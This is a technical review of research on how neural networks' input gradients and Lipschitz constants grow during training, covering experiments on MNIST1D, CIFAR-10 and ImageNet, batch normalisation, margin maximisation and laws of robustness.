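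The growth factor also depends on when training stops. Khromov and Singh stopped once the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights had a norm of about 0.01, which took 83,000 epochs, or 664,000 weight updates. Stopping this run at epoch 1,000 would have given a factor of 3.6, although the learning rate was still warming up then. From epoch 2,500, the largest gradient rose roughly as the 0.46th power of the number of epochs, so each doubling of the training time added about 38%. This power law fits the data closely ($R^2 = 0.9986$), so a longer run would probably have given a factor above 63, although Khromov and Singh describe the curve as eventually levelling off.

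A network could be steepest away from its training examples, so Khromov and Singh computed the Jacobian at about a million points, including the test examples and weighted averages of pairs of examples. The largest Jacobian norm among these points was much closer to the training-set maximum than to the product of spectral norms.

### How the loss, the data and the optimiser affect growth

Khromov and Singh found similar growth when they trained networks with the squared error instead of the cross-entropy, and the trained gradients were only "marginally lower". The growth is therefore not peculiar to the cross-entropy, which can always fall further on a correctly classified example if the logits grow. The squared error is lowest when the output is exactly 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The comparison is not perfectly clean, because the settings list a learning rate of 0.001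 for the squared error and 0.005 for the cross-entropy, while the caption to the plot describes the rates as equal.

The choice of output matters more. When Khromov and Singh converted the cross-entropy network's logits to probabilities and differentiated those instead, the largest gradient was far smaller. Where the network is confident, its probabilities barely change with the input, even if its logits change steeply.

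Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, led to much larger input gradients than SGD. They were larger both at the same epoch and at the end of training, which took 1,100 epochs with Adam and 83,000 with SGD. Adam also moved the weights further from their initial values. Both optimisers used a learning rate of 0.005, but the same rate gives very different step sizes in the two methods, so the experiment does not show how much of the difference comes from the optimiser itself.

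Between 100 and 4,000 training signals, the largest gradient after training grew as the number of signals to the power 0.37, so 40 times as much data gave a gradient about four times as large. Since the untrained networks were alike, the growth factor at width 256 would have been only about 16 with 100 signals.

The effect of width is not monotonic. Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour images in ten classes. The width is the number of channels in the first layer. For one run at each width, the largest Jacobian norms after training were:

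| Width | 5 | 7 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Jacobian norm | 148 | 634 | 756 | 172 | 124 | 106 |

The largest gradient peaks close to the width, between 11 and 12, at which the network has as many parameters as there are training images. Networks near this width have barely enough capacity to fit the data, and their test loss peaks too, a pattern known as double descent. Wider networks fit the same images with smaller gradients. Khromov and Singh found the same rise and fall of the largest gradient in fully connected networks and vision transformers.

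Wrong labels can make the gradient larger or smaller. In another set of CIFAR-10 experiments, Khromov and Singh shuffled between 0% and 100% of the labels. As long as a network could still fit the labels, more shuffling made its largest gradient larger. Beyond a certain amount of shuffling, which was higher for wider networks, the gradient fell. Their explanation is that a network without the capacity to memorise random labels does best by giving nearly the same output for every input, and a constant function has a gradient of zero.

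Regularisation reduces this growth. In a 20-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, gradients were smaller with stronger weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, and with stronger dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The factors of 63 and 40 come from networks trained without either.

Networks can also be designed to cap the gradient. Khromov and Singh trained networks on MNIST1D while holding the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms to at most 10, or at most 1. To let these networks still fit the data, they multiplied the logits by a constant, 10 in the first case and 40 in the second. Counting this constant as part of the network raises the caps on the logit gradient to 100 and 40, both above the 24 that the unconstrained network reached. So capping the spectral norms does not necessarily keep the logit gradient small.

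### ImageNet classifiers

Khromov and Singh tested whether growth also occurs in networks of practical size by training ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a set of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They used a standard recipe of 90 epochs of SGD with momentum and weight decay, cutting the learning rate tenfold every 30 epochs. At each of eleven checkpoints, they computed the largest Jacobian norm over the same 200,000 training images. They also tracked one 12-layer vision transformer, using 50,000 images. They could not compute a product of layer constants for the transformer, because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant when their inputs are unbounded.

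Khromov and Singh conclude that gradients also tend to grow in these bigger models. However, they show the results as curves without giving starting and final values, so there is no ImageNet growth factor to compare with the factors of 63 and 40. They do give rates for the last part of the ResNet-50 runs, from epoch 60 to epoch 90. The largest Jacobian norm rose as the 0.49th power of the number of epochs, or about 22% over that period. The product of spectral norms rose as the 7.32nd power, or about 20-fold, so tracking only the product would greatly overestimate how fast the gradient was growing.

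For a trained ResNet-18, the paper's figures imply a largest Jacobian norm of about 279 over the ImageNet training set. The largest norm in a random sample of 200,000 images averaged 249, so samples of that size underestimate the maximum by about 10%. Mixing pairs of the 1,000 images with the largest norms raised the norms by less than a factor of two.

Such measurements may be rare because they take so much computation. With 1,000 logits and 150,528 input values, the Jacobian for each image has about 150 million entries. Khromov and Singh estimate that finding the largest Jacobian norm over all of ImageNet at a single checkpoint takes almost as much computation as training the network.

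### The largest gradient and the average gradient

All the growth factors so far describe the steepest training example. A typical example could behave differently, so Khromov and Singh also recorded the average Jacobian norm over the training set. They give no growth factor for the average, but they compare growth rates late in training. Each entry in the table is an exponent p, meaning that the quantity grew in proportion to the number of epochs raised to the power p.

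| Network and loss | Largest norm | Average norm | Product of spectral norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST1D, cross-entropy | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Fully connected, MNIST1D, squared error | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, cross-entropy | 0.49 | 0.48 | 7.32 |

In the three networks trained with cross-entropy, the average rose almost in step with the maximum, so the late growth was general rather than caused by a few extreme examples.

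The largest input gradient grows faster with network depth than the average does. Khromov and Singh trained networks with one to five hidden layers of 64 units on MNIST1D. By their fitted trends, going from two hidden layers to five multiplied the largest gradient after training by 6.4, but the average by only 3. In residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, a few images had much larger Jacobian norms than the rest.

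A robustness guarantee for every input requires a bound on the largest gradient, while the typical adversarial distance depends on the gradients at typical inputs.

### Why the loss gradient can fall while logit gradients grow

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also measured gradients after training. Their predictions for random weights still held, and gradients on the training data had fallen. These results seem at first to conflict with the growth described above.

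"First-Order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension" enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained a convolutional network at each size. The networks had the same number of parameters and nearly the same structure, and ordinary training gave the same accuracy at every size. After this training, the average $\ell_1$ norm of the loss gradient on test images grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input values, as the paper's theorems predict for untrained networks. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, weakened the dependence on $d$, but accuracy began to fall when the training attacks were strong enough to nearly remove it.

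This result compares trained networks of different input sizes, not each network before and after training. If the $\ell_1$ norm before training is $c\sqrt{d}$ and training multiplies it by $G$, the norm afterwards is $Gc\sqrt{d}$. As long as $G$ is about the same at every input size, the norm still scales as $\sqrt{d}$, whether $G$ is 1 or 60.

The persistence of this scaling still shows that ordinary training did not find a solution that would have avoided it. A network could average each block of copied pixels and then classify the original small image. Its accuracy would be the same at every size, because copying pixels adds no information, and the $\ell_1$ norm of its gradient would not depend on $d$.

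The results also seem to conflict on whether gradients grow or shrink. After about 50 epochs, the loss gradients that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured fell steadily on the training images and rose on the test images. The loss gradient shrinks as the network assigns less probability to wrong classes. This probability is close to zero on well-fitted training images, but it can be close to one on a test image that the network gets wrong.

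In the earlier example, the logit gradients grew 40-fold while the loss gradient on a training image became about 20 times smaller. If the differences between logit gradients have length 1 before training, the loss gradient falls from about 0.9 to 0.04 on the training images. Suppose the network does equally well on 90% of the test images but is confidently wrong on the other 10%, where the loss gradient is about 40. The average loss gradient on test images is then $0.9 \times 0.04 + 0.1 \times 40$, or about 4, which is more than four times its value before training.

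The cross-entropy on the test images in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments fits this account. It rose later in training while the error rate kept falling. This happens when a network makes fewer mistakes but assigns increasingly high probabilities to its remaining wrong answers.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest instead that, away from the training images, networks "tend to recover their prior gradient-properties", meaning the large gradients they had before training. Loss gradients alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations, because they depend on both the slope of the logits and the probability of a wrong class. The Jacobian norms that Khromov and Singh measured do not depend on that probability. When they added random noise to MNIST1D signals, or attacked CIFAR-10 images, the largest Jacobian norm hardly changed. In a network of width 20, for example, it was 172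 on the original images and 173 on the attacked ones. This suggests that the logit gradients stay as large as training made them, at least near the training examples.

In a 20-layer residual network, Khromov and Singh found almost no correlation (0.03) between an example's loss and its Jacobian norm. Knowing that an image has a small loss therefore barely helps predict how steeply the logits change around it.

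### How the starting scale changes the growth factor

With the usual He initialisation, the gradient of a logit has a typical length of about one before training. The MNIST1D network of width 256 started with a largest Jacobian norm of only 0.369, even though the Jacobian covers ten logits. Khromov and Singh used the PyTorch library, whose default initialisation probably explains the small value. For fully connected layers, it gives the weights a variance of $1/(3n)$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to a unit. He initialisation uses $2/n$, six times as much. With PyTorch's default, each entry of this network's Jacobian has a variance of 1/720, and random-matrix theory predicts a spectral norm of about 0.35 when all ten outputs are active, close to the measured value.

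If both layers had used He initialisation, every weight would have started $\sqrt{6}$ times larger. Because the network has two layers and no biases, its gradient would have started six times larger, at about 2.2. If training had still ended at 24.2, the gradient would have grown by a factor of 11 instead of 66. Khromov and Singh did not test whether larger initial weights lead to the same final gradient, but the calculation shows how much a growth factor can depend on the default initialisation.

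Input gradients grow by a larger factor in deeper networks. Under PyTorch's default initialisation, each additional hidden layer multiplies the initial gradient by about $1/\sqrt{6}$, or 0.41, so three more layers should shrink it about 15-fold. The trend that Khromov and Singh fitted to the average norm before training agrees well with this, falling 13-fold between two and five hidden layers. Over the same range, the largest norm before training fell about 10-fold, while the largest norm after training rose 6.4-fold. The growth factor of the largest gradient therefore rose about 64-fold, and the smaller starting value contributed more to this than the larger final one. With He initialisation, the typical initial gradient would not depend on depth, so the contribution from the smaller starting value would largely disappear.

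Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 that reduced the image size in different ways, with 20 networks of each kind. Some used strided convolutions, which skip positions, and others used three layers of 2×2 average pooling. According to their theorem, the pooling layers make the initial gradient 8 times smaller. During training, the gradients of the networks with average pooling grew about tenfold, while those of the strided networks did not. This growth undid much of the initial reduction from pooling, but the networks with average pooling remained more robust than the others. Of the networks in these experiments, the strided ones come closest to showing little growth, although the paper gives no exact ratio for them.

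Modern designs often start much further from the usual scale. For the next two, the argument is arithmetic and not measurement.

A residual block computes $x + s\,g(x)$, where $g$ is a small network called the residual branch and $s$ is a scale factor. Some designs set $s$ to zero or nearly zero before training, so that each block at first just passes on its input. If instead $s = 1$, there is no normalisation, and each random branch on its own preserves the typical length of a gradient, then the two terms are uncorrelated and every block doubles the gradient's mean square. Over 16 blocks, the number in ResNet-50, the length would grow by a factor of $2^8 = 256$. Two networks that differ only in $s$ could therefore start with input gradients 256 times apart in length. If they reached the same function after training, their growth factors would differ by the same ratio.

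The growth factor also depends on the scale of the output layer's initial weights. Multiplying these weights by $s$ multiplies the initial gradient by $s$. If training ends at the same network, the growth factor is therefore 100 times larger with $s = 0.01$ than with $s = 1$. With $s = 0$, the initial gradient is zero for every input, so the growth factor is undefined.

Rescaling the inputs changes the gradient by the same factor before and after training, so the ratio between the two stays the same. One example is dividing all pixel values by their standard deviation, as is usual for ImageNet.

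A measurement of gradient growth is much easier to interpret if it includes the gradient's size before and after training, in stated input units. For comparison with the random-weight theorems, the gradient that the theorem assumes is often a more useful baseline than the network's gradient at initialization.

### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation rescales each feature inside the network to have mean zero and variance one over the current batch of examples. It is common in image classifiers, including ResNet-50, and it makes the starting scale harder to define.

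*A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (2019) analysed wide, fully connected networks with random weights and batch normalisation in every layer. In these networks, backpropagated gradients grow exponentially with depth. Changing the weight variance cannot prevent this, because the normalisation cancels any rescaling of the weights. If each layer enlarged the gradient by 20%, 50 layers would enlarge it about 9,000-fold. A network that starts with such a large input gradient might well have a smaller one after training.

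The same paper contains a hint that this happens. After a single optimisation step, the networks settled into a state where the gradients had a "dramatically smaller dynamic range", so their sizes differed far less. This suggests that the gradient reaching the input fell sharply. But it is not a measured growth factor for the input gradient, and it concerns deep networks without skip connections, which engineers seldom use.

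During training, a batch-normalisation layer uses the mean and variance of the current batch, so the output for one image depends on the other images in the batch. When the trained network is in use, the layer uses stored averages instead. Common software initially sets the stored mean to 0 and the stored variance to 1, so an untrained network in this second mode does not normalise anything. Its initial gradient can then be quite different from the gradient in training mode. Growth factors for networks with batch normalisation should therefore be reported with the mode used to measure them.

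A stronger theoretical result appeared in 2026. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, proved that the Lipschitz constant of a network with batch normalisation can grow exponentially with depth even if no weight matrix stretches its input at all. Their networks have no nonlinear activation functions. Each layer multiplies the batch, written as a matrix $X$, by an orthogonal matrix, which only rotates or reflects, and then scales every column to length one. For any depth $m$ there are orthogonal matrices for which

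$$\mathrm{Lip} \;\geq\; C e^{\gamma m},$$

where $C$ and $\gamma$ are positive constants that do not depend on $m$. The product of the weight matrices' spectral norms is 1 in this case, so weight norms alone give no warning of the instability.

The proof compares two batches that are exponentially close. The first is rank-deficient, meaning its columns are linearly dependent, while the second has columns that are barely independent. Rotations and rescalings can never give the first batch full rank, but with suitably chosen matrices they gradually spread the second batch's columns into clearly different directions. After $m$ layers, the two outputs are a fixed distance apart.

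The theorem shows that such weights exist, but not that random initialisation or training produces them. In a numerical test with two-by-two batches, Soleymani and colleagues chose each rotation to spread the next layer's output as evenly as possible. The ratio of output change to input change grew exponentially with depth for their special pair of batches, but stayed almost flat for random pairs of nearby batches, at both the median and the 95th percentile. The largest gradient over a whole domain can therefore be exponentially larger than the gradient at typical points. Khromov and Singh found that the training-set maximum was a good guide to the largest gradient near the data, but a search of the training set could easily miss points like these. The input in this theorem is also a whole batch, so a change to a single image is only a special case.

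Soleymani and colleagues also tested a trained 56-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. Noise that introduced new directions into the image matrix lowered accuracy much more than noise of equal energy that changed only the matrix's singular values. This agrees with their theory but does not show that batch normalisation is the cause. Pixel noise is also much rougher than noise confined to an image's existing patterns, and a network without batch normalisation might be just as sensitive to it.

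In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) compared networks with and without batch normalisation on five standard datasets. Batch normalisation lowered robustness to small adversarial changes and to noise by double-digit percentages. When they replaced it with weight decay, vulnerability no longer depended on the input dimension.

That last finding means that the $\sqrt{d}$ scaling Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found after training may depend on batch normalisation, which all the networks in their experiments had after every convolution. However, they also proved the scaling for random networks without batch normalisation. Galloway and colleagues measured robustness, not gradients, so we cannot tell from their results whether batch normalisation raises the growth factor, the initial gradient or both.

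### Later work and language models

Researchers have added little to these measurements since 2023. In a July 2026 survey, Luo and colleagues still call the way Lipschitz continuity evolves during training "an open problem".

Most of the newer work is theoretical and concerns bounds rather than the gradients. *Optimization-Induced Dynamics of Lipschitz Continuity in Neural Networks* (Luo, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) models SGD training as a continuous-time random process and derives how the product of the layers' spectral norms changes. Luo's doctoral thesis, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2025), includes this work and has a proposition on unbounded growth of that product near convergence. Such growth fits the steady late rise that Khromov and Singh measured. But in ResNet-50 the product grew 20-fold while the largest measured gradient grew by 22%, so the product's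 growth is a poor substitute for measuring the gradient.

*Width Independent Bounds for the Local Lipschitz Constant of Deep Neural Networks* (Krahmer) gives theoretical bounds on the input gradient that do not get worse as the network becomes wider. They hold at random initialisation and after lazy training, in which every weight moves very little.

For language models, the natural equivalent of the input gradient is the derivative of a logit with respect to the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the words or word fragments of a text. Khromov and Singh named language as a direction for future research. There seems to be no published growth factor for this derivative, although a paper on another subject could contain one.

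*Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026), the nearest recent work, studies how a small perturbation at one point in a language model's training affects the model later. After 1,000 further steps, 75% of the generated texts were still identical when the perturbation came at a checkpoint with low sensitivity, compared with none at a checkpoint with high sensitivity. These figures measure the stability of the training process, not how strongly a finished model responds to a change in its input.

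Measuring gradients with respect to embeddings would pose a further difficulty, because training also changes the embeddings. If all embedding vectors became ten times longer during training and the first layer's weights ten times smaller, the model's output for each text would stay the same, but its gradient with respect to the embeddings would be ten times smaller. Multiplying the gradient by the typical length of an embedding would remove this effect and give the change in the logit per relative change in the input.

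## How steep must a network become to fit its labels?

To fit its labels, a network must give clearly different outputs for inputs that may be close together, which requires a steep slope somewhere between them. The required slope depends on the distance between the inputs and on how far apart the outputs must be for the loss to be low. Fitting the labels accounts for some of the growth in input gradients, but the slopes it requires are mostly well below the largest that Khromov and Singh measured.

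### Two inputs with opposite labels

Take a network with a single output $f$ and two training inputs, $x_+$ with label +1 and $x_-$ with label −1, a distance $\delta$ apart. If the network fits both with a margin of at least $\gamma$, then $f(x_+) \geq \gamma$ and $f(x_-) \leq -\gamma$. Along the straight line from $x_-$ to $x_+$, the output rises by at least $2\gamma$ over a distance $\delta$. Its slope must equal or exceed the average somewhere on the line, so

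$$\max \|\nabla f\|_2 \;\geq\; \frac{2\gamma}{\delta}.$$

The loss determines the margin $\gamma$. For the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-\gamma})$, which is the cross-entropy for two classes, a loss of 0.001 requires a margin of about 6.9. The slope must then be at least 2.8 if the inputs are 5 apart, and at least 28 if they are 0.5 apart. The required slope depends much more strongly on the distance than on the loss. Halving the distance doubles the slope, but doubling it through the margin would require a loss about 1,000 times smaller.

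*Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) also notes, without the formula, that if two training points of different classes are very close, any classifier that fits both has a large Lipschitz constant near them.

A whole training set requires no steeper slope than its closest pair with opposite labels. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, prove this with an explicit function. Let $2r$ be the smallest distance between the two classes, and define

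$$f(x) = \frac{\mathrm{dist}(x, \text{negative class}) - \mathrm{dist}(x, \text{positive class})}{2r}.$$

At a positive example, the distance to the positive class is zero and the distance to the negative class is at least $2r$, so $f \geq 1$. Similarly, $f \leq -1$ at negative examples. Each distance changes by at most one unit per unit of movement, so the slope of $f$ never exceeds $1/r$. Multiplying $f$ by $\gamma$ gives a margin of $\gamma$ and a largest slope of $\gamma/r$, which equals $2\gamma/\delta$ for the closest pair. But computing $f$ requires storing every training example, and a network with few parameters may be unable to approximate it.

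### How far apart are the classes in image datasets?

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, measured the distance from each image to the nearest image of another class, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The table gives the smallest such distance in each dataset and the slope a network needs at that distance to reach a loss of 0.001. With several classes, this is the slope of the difference between two logits, because a cross-entropy of 0.001 puts the correct logit at least 6.9 above every other.

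| Dataset | Smallest $\ell_2$ distance between classes | Required slope |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 5.24 | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.61 | 3.8 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 3.03 | 4.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.00 | 6.9 |
| German traffic signs | 0.90 | 15 |

Before training, the difference between two logits has a gradient of length about 1.4. If the network reads pixel values in this range, the gradient must therefore grow by a factor of about 2 to 11. Engineers often divide pixel values by their standard deviation first. If the standard deviation is 0.25, all distances become four times larger and the required gradients four times smaller. For CIFAR-10, the required length drops to about 1. The untrained network already exceeds this, so training would have to change the gradient's direction but not increase its length.

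These distances come from subsets, usually of 10,000 images, and larger sets contain closer pairs. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, Risse and colleagues found a smallest distance of 0.27 for CIFAR-10, while Yang and colleagues found 0.212 in the training set. For $\ell_\infty$ distances, the two-point bound applies to the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm, which must be at least $13.8/0.212$, or about 65. In a random network with 3072 inputs, the gradient of the difference between two logits already has an $\ell_1$ norm of about 62.

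A few unusual images can completely change how steep a network must be to fit its labels. Risse and colleagues removed duplicates and corrupted images before measuring. Yang and colleagues found that SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, contains the same image under two different labels, which no function can fit. Near-duplicates with different labels would require an extremely steep slope between them but have no effect elsewhere. Shuffling the labels creates many such pairs, since similar images of one class then often receive different labels. This is consistent with the larger gradients that Khromov and Singh measured in networks that fit shuffled labels.

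### Why cross-entropy keeps raising the margin

A loss of 0.001 is an arbitrary stopping point, because larger logits can always reduce the cross-entropy of correctly classified examples further.

*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two inputs, −1 and 1, whose labels are also −1 and 1. With the model $f(x) = Wx$, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-W})$ and the input gradient is $W$. Under gradient descent with very small steps, $W$ grows at a rate of $1/(1 + e^{W})$, or about $e^{-W}$ once $W$ is large. This gives $W \approx \ln t$, where $t$ is the training time, and the loss falls as $1/t$. The gradient therefore grows without limit but very slowly, doubling from 6.9 to 13.8 between $t = 1{,}000$ and $t = 1{,}000{,}000$.

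Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that every linear classifier behaves this way if some linear classifier can fit the training data perfectly. For almost all such datasets, the weights follow

$$w(t) = \hat{w} \ln t + \text{a bounded remainder},$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the shortest vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The reason is that an example with margin $m$ contributes to the weight update in proportion to $e^{-m}$. Late in training, only the examples with the smallest margins still matter, and the updates keep pushing the weights in the direction that raises those margins most efficiently. The input gradient of a linear classifier is $w$ itself, so its length grows in proportion to $\ln t$.

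Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without regularisation and recorded the norm of its last layer.

| Epoch | Norm of last layer | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The norm kept rising after the network had fitted nearly every training image, by 36% between epochs 400 and 4,000. Over the same period, the margin that corresponds to the average loss rose by 68%, from about 6.2 to 10.4, so the earlier layers probably contributed too. The validation loss rose while the error fell, as in the experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues.

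*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) gives the corresponding result for deep networks. A network is homogeneous of order $L$ if multiplying all its weights by any $c > 0$ multiplies its output by $c^L$. A ReLU network with $L$ layers and no biases has this property. Lyu and Li divide the smallest margin on the training set by $\|\theta\|^L$, where $\theta$ is the vector of all weights. This normalised margin measures how well the network separates the data, regardless of the overall scale of its weights.

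Lyu and Li assume a loss with an exponential tail, such as cross-entropy, and a network that at some point fits all its training examples. For ReLU networks, they also assume infinitely small training steps. Once the network fits the examples, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases, and the norm of the weights grows as $(\ln t)^{1/L}$. The margin itself scales as the $L$-th power of this norm, so it grows as $\ln t$ at any depth. If the direction of the weights converges, the input gradient grows at the same rate.

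Raising the learning rate as the loss falls can make this growth much faster. Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST this way, and the loss dropped below $10^{-800}$ within 9,000 epochs. Such a loss requires a margin of over 1,800. For two digits of different classes that are 3.03 apart, the two-point bound then requires a slope of at least about 1,200. The normalised margin rose throughout, so the gradient can become very large while the separation between classes improves.

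### The slope that the labels need and the slope that the loss needs

The two-point argument also leads to a general theorem. Béthune and colleagues proved that if training drives the logistic loss to zero on any dataset with both labels, the network's Lipschitz constant and the norm of at least one weight matrix tend to infinity. The Lipschitz constant grows because the margins must grow without bound while the distances between examples stay fixed. In their experiment with a convolutional network on MNIST, the spectral norm of the weights rose fivefold over 25 epochs, while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%.

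However, correct classification does not require any particular slope, because dividing all the logits by the network's Lipschitz constant sets that constant to 1 without changing the predictions. Béthune and colleagues capped a network's Lipschitz constant at 1 and still trained it to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels. Like Khromov and Singh, they multiplied the capped network's logits by a constant, which moves the necessary steepness from the network into the loss function. The loss therefore determines how large the output must be on either side of the sign changes that the labels require.

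If the loss stays fixed, a cap on the slope does affect what a network learns. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained networks under various caps and found that confidence matched accuracy best with a cap of about 32. A network capped at 1 was much less accurate, and its logits had to be multiplied by only 1.85 after training to match its confidence to its accuracy. They explain that a low cap prevents the network from fitting sharp transitions between classes. The best cap depends on the data and the architecture. The cap limits the product of the layers' constants, so the actual gradients may have been smaller than 32.

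### Does the explanation work for squared error?

Unlimited margin growth cannot explain all of the measured growth in input gradients. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that, for a linear model, squared-error regression has finite solutions, while cross-entropy on separable data has no minimum at finite weights. Once a network's logits match their targets, enlarging them increases the squared error. Yet Khromov and Singh found gradients only marginally lower with squared error than with cross-entropy.

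With targets of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the target vectors of two classes are $\sqrt{2}$ apart. If two signals with different labels are a distance $\delta$ apart, an exact fit therefore requires a Jacobian norm of at least $\sqrt{2}/\delta$ somewhere between them. For this bound to account for a norm of 20, two such signals would have to lie within 0.07 of each other. In MNIST1D, where each signal has 40 numbers, that is a typical difference of about 0.01 per number. Unless the dataset contains such near-duplicates, most of the growth under squared error must have another cause.

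The rate of growth does not fit the margin theory well either. Late in training, the largest gradient grew faster under squared error than under cross-entropy, and even under cross-entropy it grew faster than predicted. The theory predicts growth in proportion to the logarithm of the number of weight updates, which increases about 1.2-fold from epoch 5,000 to epoch 50,000, but the largest gradient rose 2.4-fold. This prediction applies only in the limit of very long training, which this run may not have reached.

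### The law of robustness

The two-point bound ignores the size of the network. With few parameters, a network may have to be much steeper than its closest pair of examples requires, because it cannot represent a smoother function that fits all the labels. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, made this precise for squared error. Suppose a model with $p$ parameters fits $n$ examples with $d$ input coordinates, and its mean squared error is below the noise level $\sigma^2$ by at least $\epsilon$. Then, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors,

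$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The labels are noisy: $\sigma^2$, the average variance of the label given the input, is positive. A model whose error is below $\sigma^2$ has partly memorised the noise.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which here means that any function with Lipschitz constant $L$ stays close to its mean. The probability of a deviation of $t$ is at most $2\exp(-dt^2/2cL^2)$ for some constant $c$. Normally distributed inputs with a norm of about 1 satisfy this, as do uniform distributions on a sphere.
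- The output depends smoothly on the parameters, whose size is at most polynomial in $n$ and $d$.

The proof is easiest to see for random labels of ±1 and an exact fit. A function $f$ chosen before the data are drawn cannot have a mean close to both +1 and −1, so by isoperimetry it takes one of these values with probability at most about $\exp(-d/L^2)$. Roughly half of the $n$ examples have that label, so the chance that $f$ fits them all is at most about $\exp(-nd/L^2)$, ignoring constants in the exponent. The chance that at least one of $N$ such functions fits is at most $N$ times as large, which is tiny unless $L^2$ is at least of order $nd/\ln N$. A model with $p$ parameters behaves like a collection of $N$ functions with $\ln N$ of order $p$, up to logarithmic factors, which gives the law.

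Bubeck and Sellke also show that the law is nearly optimal. With $p = n(d+1)$ parameters, a model can store every example and fit each label with a smooth bump centered on its input. If the inputs have norm 1 and are well separated, the model's Lipschitz constant is of order one. For smaller $p$, first projecting the inputs onto $p/n$ dimensions gives a constant of order $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

The scale of the inputs determines whether the law requires gradients to grow during training. The formula is for inputs of norm about 1. If each coordinate has size about 1 instead, all distances are $\sqrt{d}$ times larger and the bound becomes $\sqrt{n/p}$. A random network has a gradient of about 1 in both cases. With the second scaling, which is usual in practice, a network with more parameters than examples is already as steep as the law requires before training. The law then limits how far training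 could flatten the network. A slope of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which would put the boundary at a distance comparable to the input's norm, needs about $nd$ parameters.

The MNIST1D network of width 256 has 12,800 weights and was trained on 4,000 signals of 40 numbers each. Ignoring constant factors, the law gives a slope of 3.5 for inputs of norm 1, or 0.56 for coordinates of size 1. The largest measured gradient was 24.2. The bound is much weaker when the constants are included. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives an explicit version with a factor of 1/512, which applies only to datasets of more than about 11,000 examples.

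The factor $\sqrt{d}$ comes from assuming isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) dropped this assumption for bounded inputs in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*. Peter reports that they obtained a bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$ and another of order $n^{1/d}$ that holds for any number of parameters. For MNIST, which has 60,000 images of 784 pixels each, $n^{1/d}$ is only 1.014.

Peter proved that the original rate holds under a weaker form of concentration, which allows heavier tails, as long as a measure of the model's complexity does not exceed $61n$. This measure is at least about four times the number of parameters, so a model with $nd$ parameters exceeds the limit whenever $d$ is larger than about 16. A weaker bound still applies to such models, and Peter showed that this weakening is unavoidable for some input distributions.

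### A version for classifiers

The original law is awkward for classification because scaling the logits changes the Lipschitz constant but not the predictions. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) replaces the Lipschitz constant with class stability, the average distance from an input to the decision boundary.

For a finite collection of classifiers, $p$ now stands for the logarithm of their number, which plays the role of the parameter count. The theorem assumes isoperimetry, $p \geq n$, some mild regularity, and that even the best classifier in the collection has an error rate $R^*$ of at least $\epsilon$ on new data. With high probability, any classifier whose training error is below $R^* - \epsilon$ has a class stability of at most

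$$\max\left\{ \frac{3K}{\epsilon}\sqrt{\frac{c\,p}{nd}},\;\; \sqrt{\frac{8c}{d}\ln\frac{6K}{\epsilon}} \right\},$$

where $K$ is an unspecified constant. When $p$ is close to $n$, both terms are of order $1/\sqrt{d}$ for inputs of norm about 1. This is the same fraction of the input's norm as in the random-weight theorems, although the proof makes no assumption about how training chose the weights. A larger average distance requires $p$ to approach $nd$.

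To cover networks with continuous weights, von Berg and colleagues use the average of $|g(x)|/\mathrm{Lip}(g)$, where $g$ is the network's output before taking the sign. This average is a lower bound on the class stability and satisfies a similar inequality. A well-fitted network that is too small must therefore have a large Lipschitz constant relative to its typical output. The theorem neither requires nor rules out that both grow by the same factor during training.

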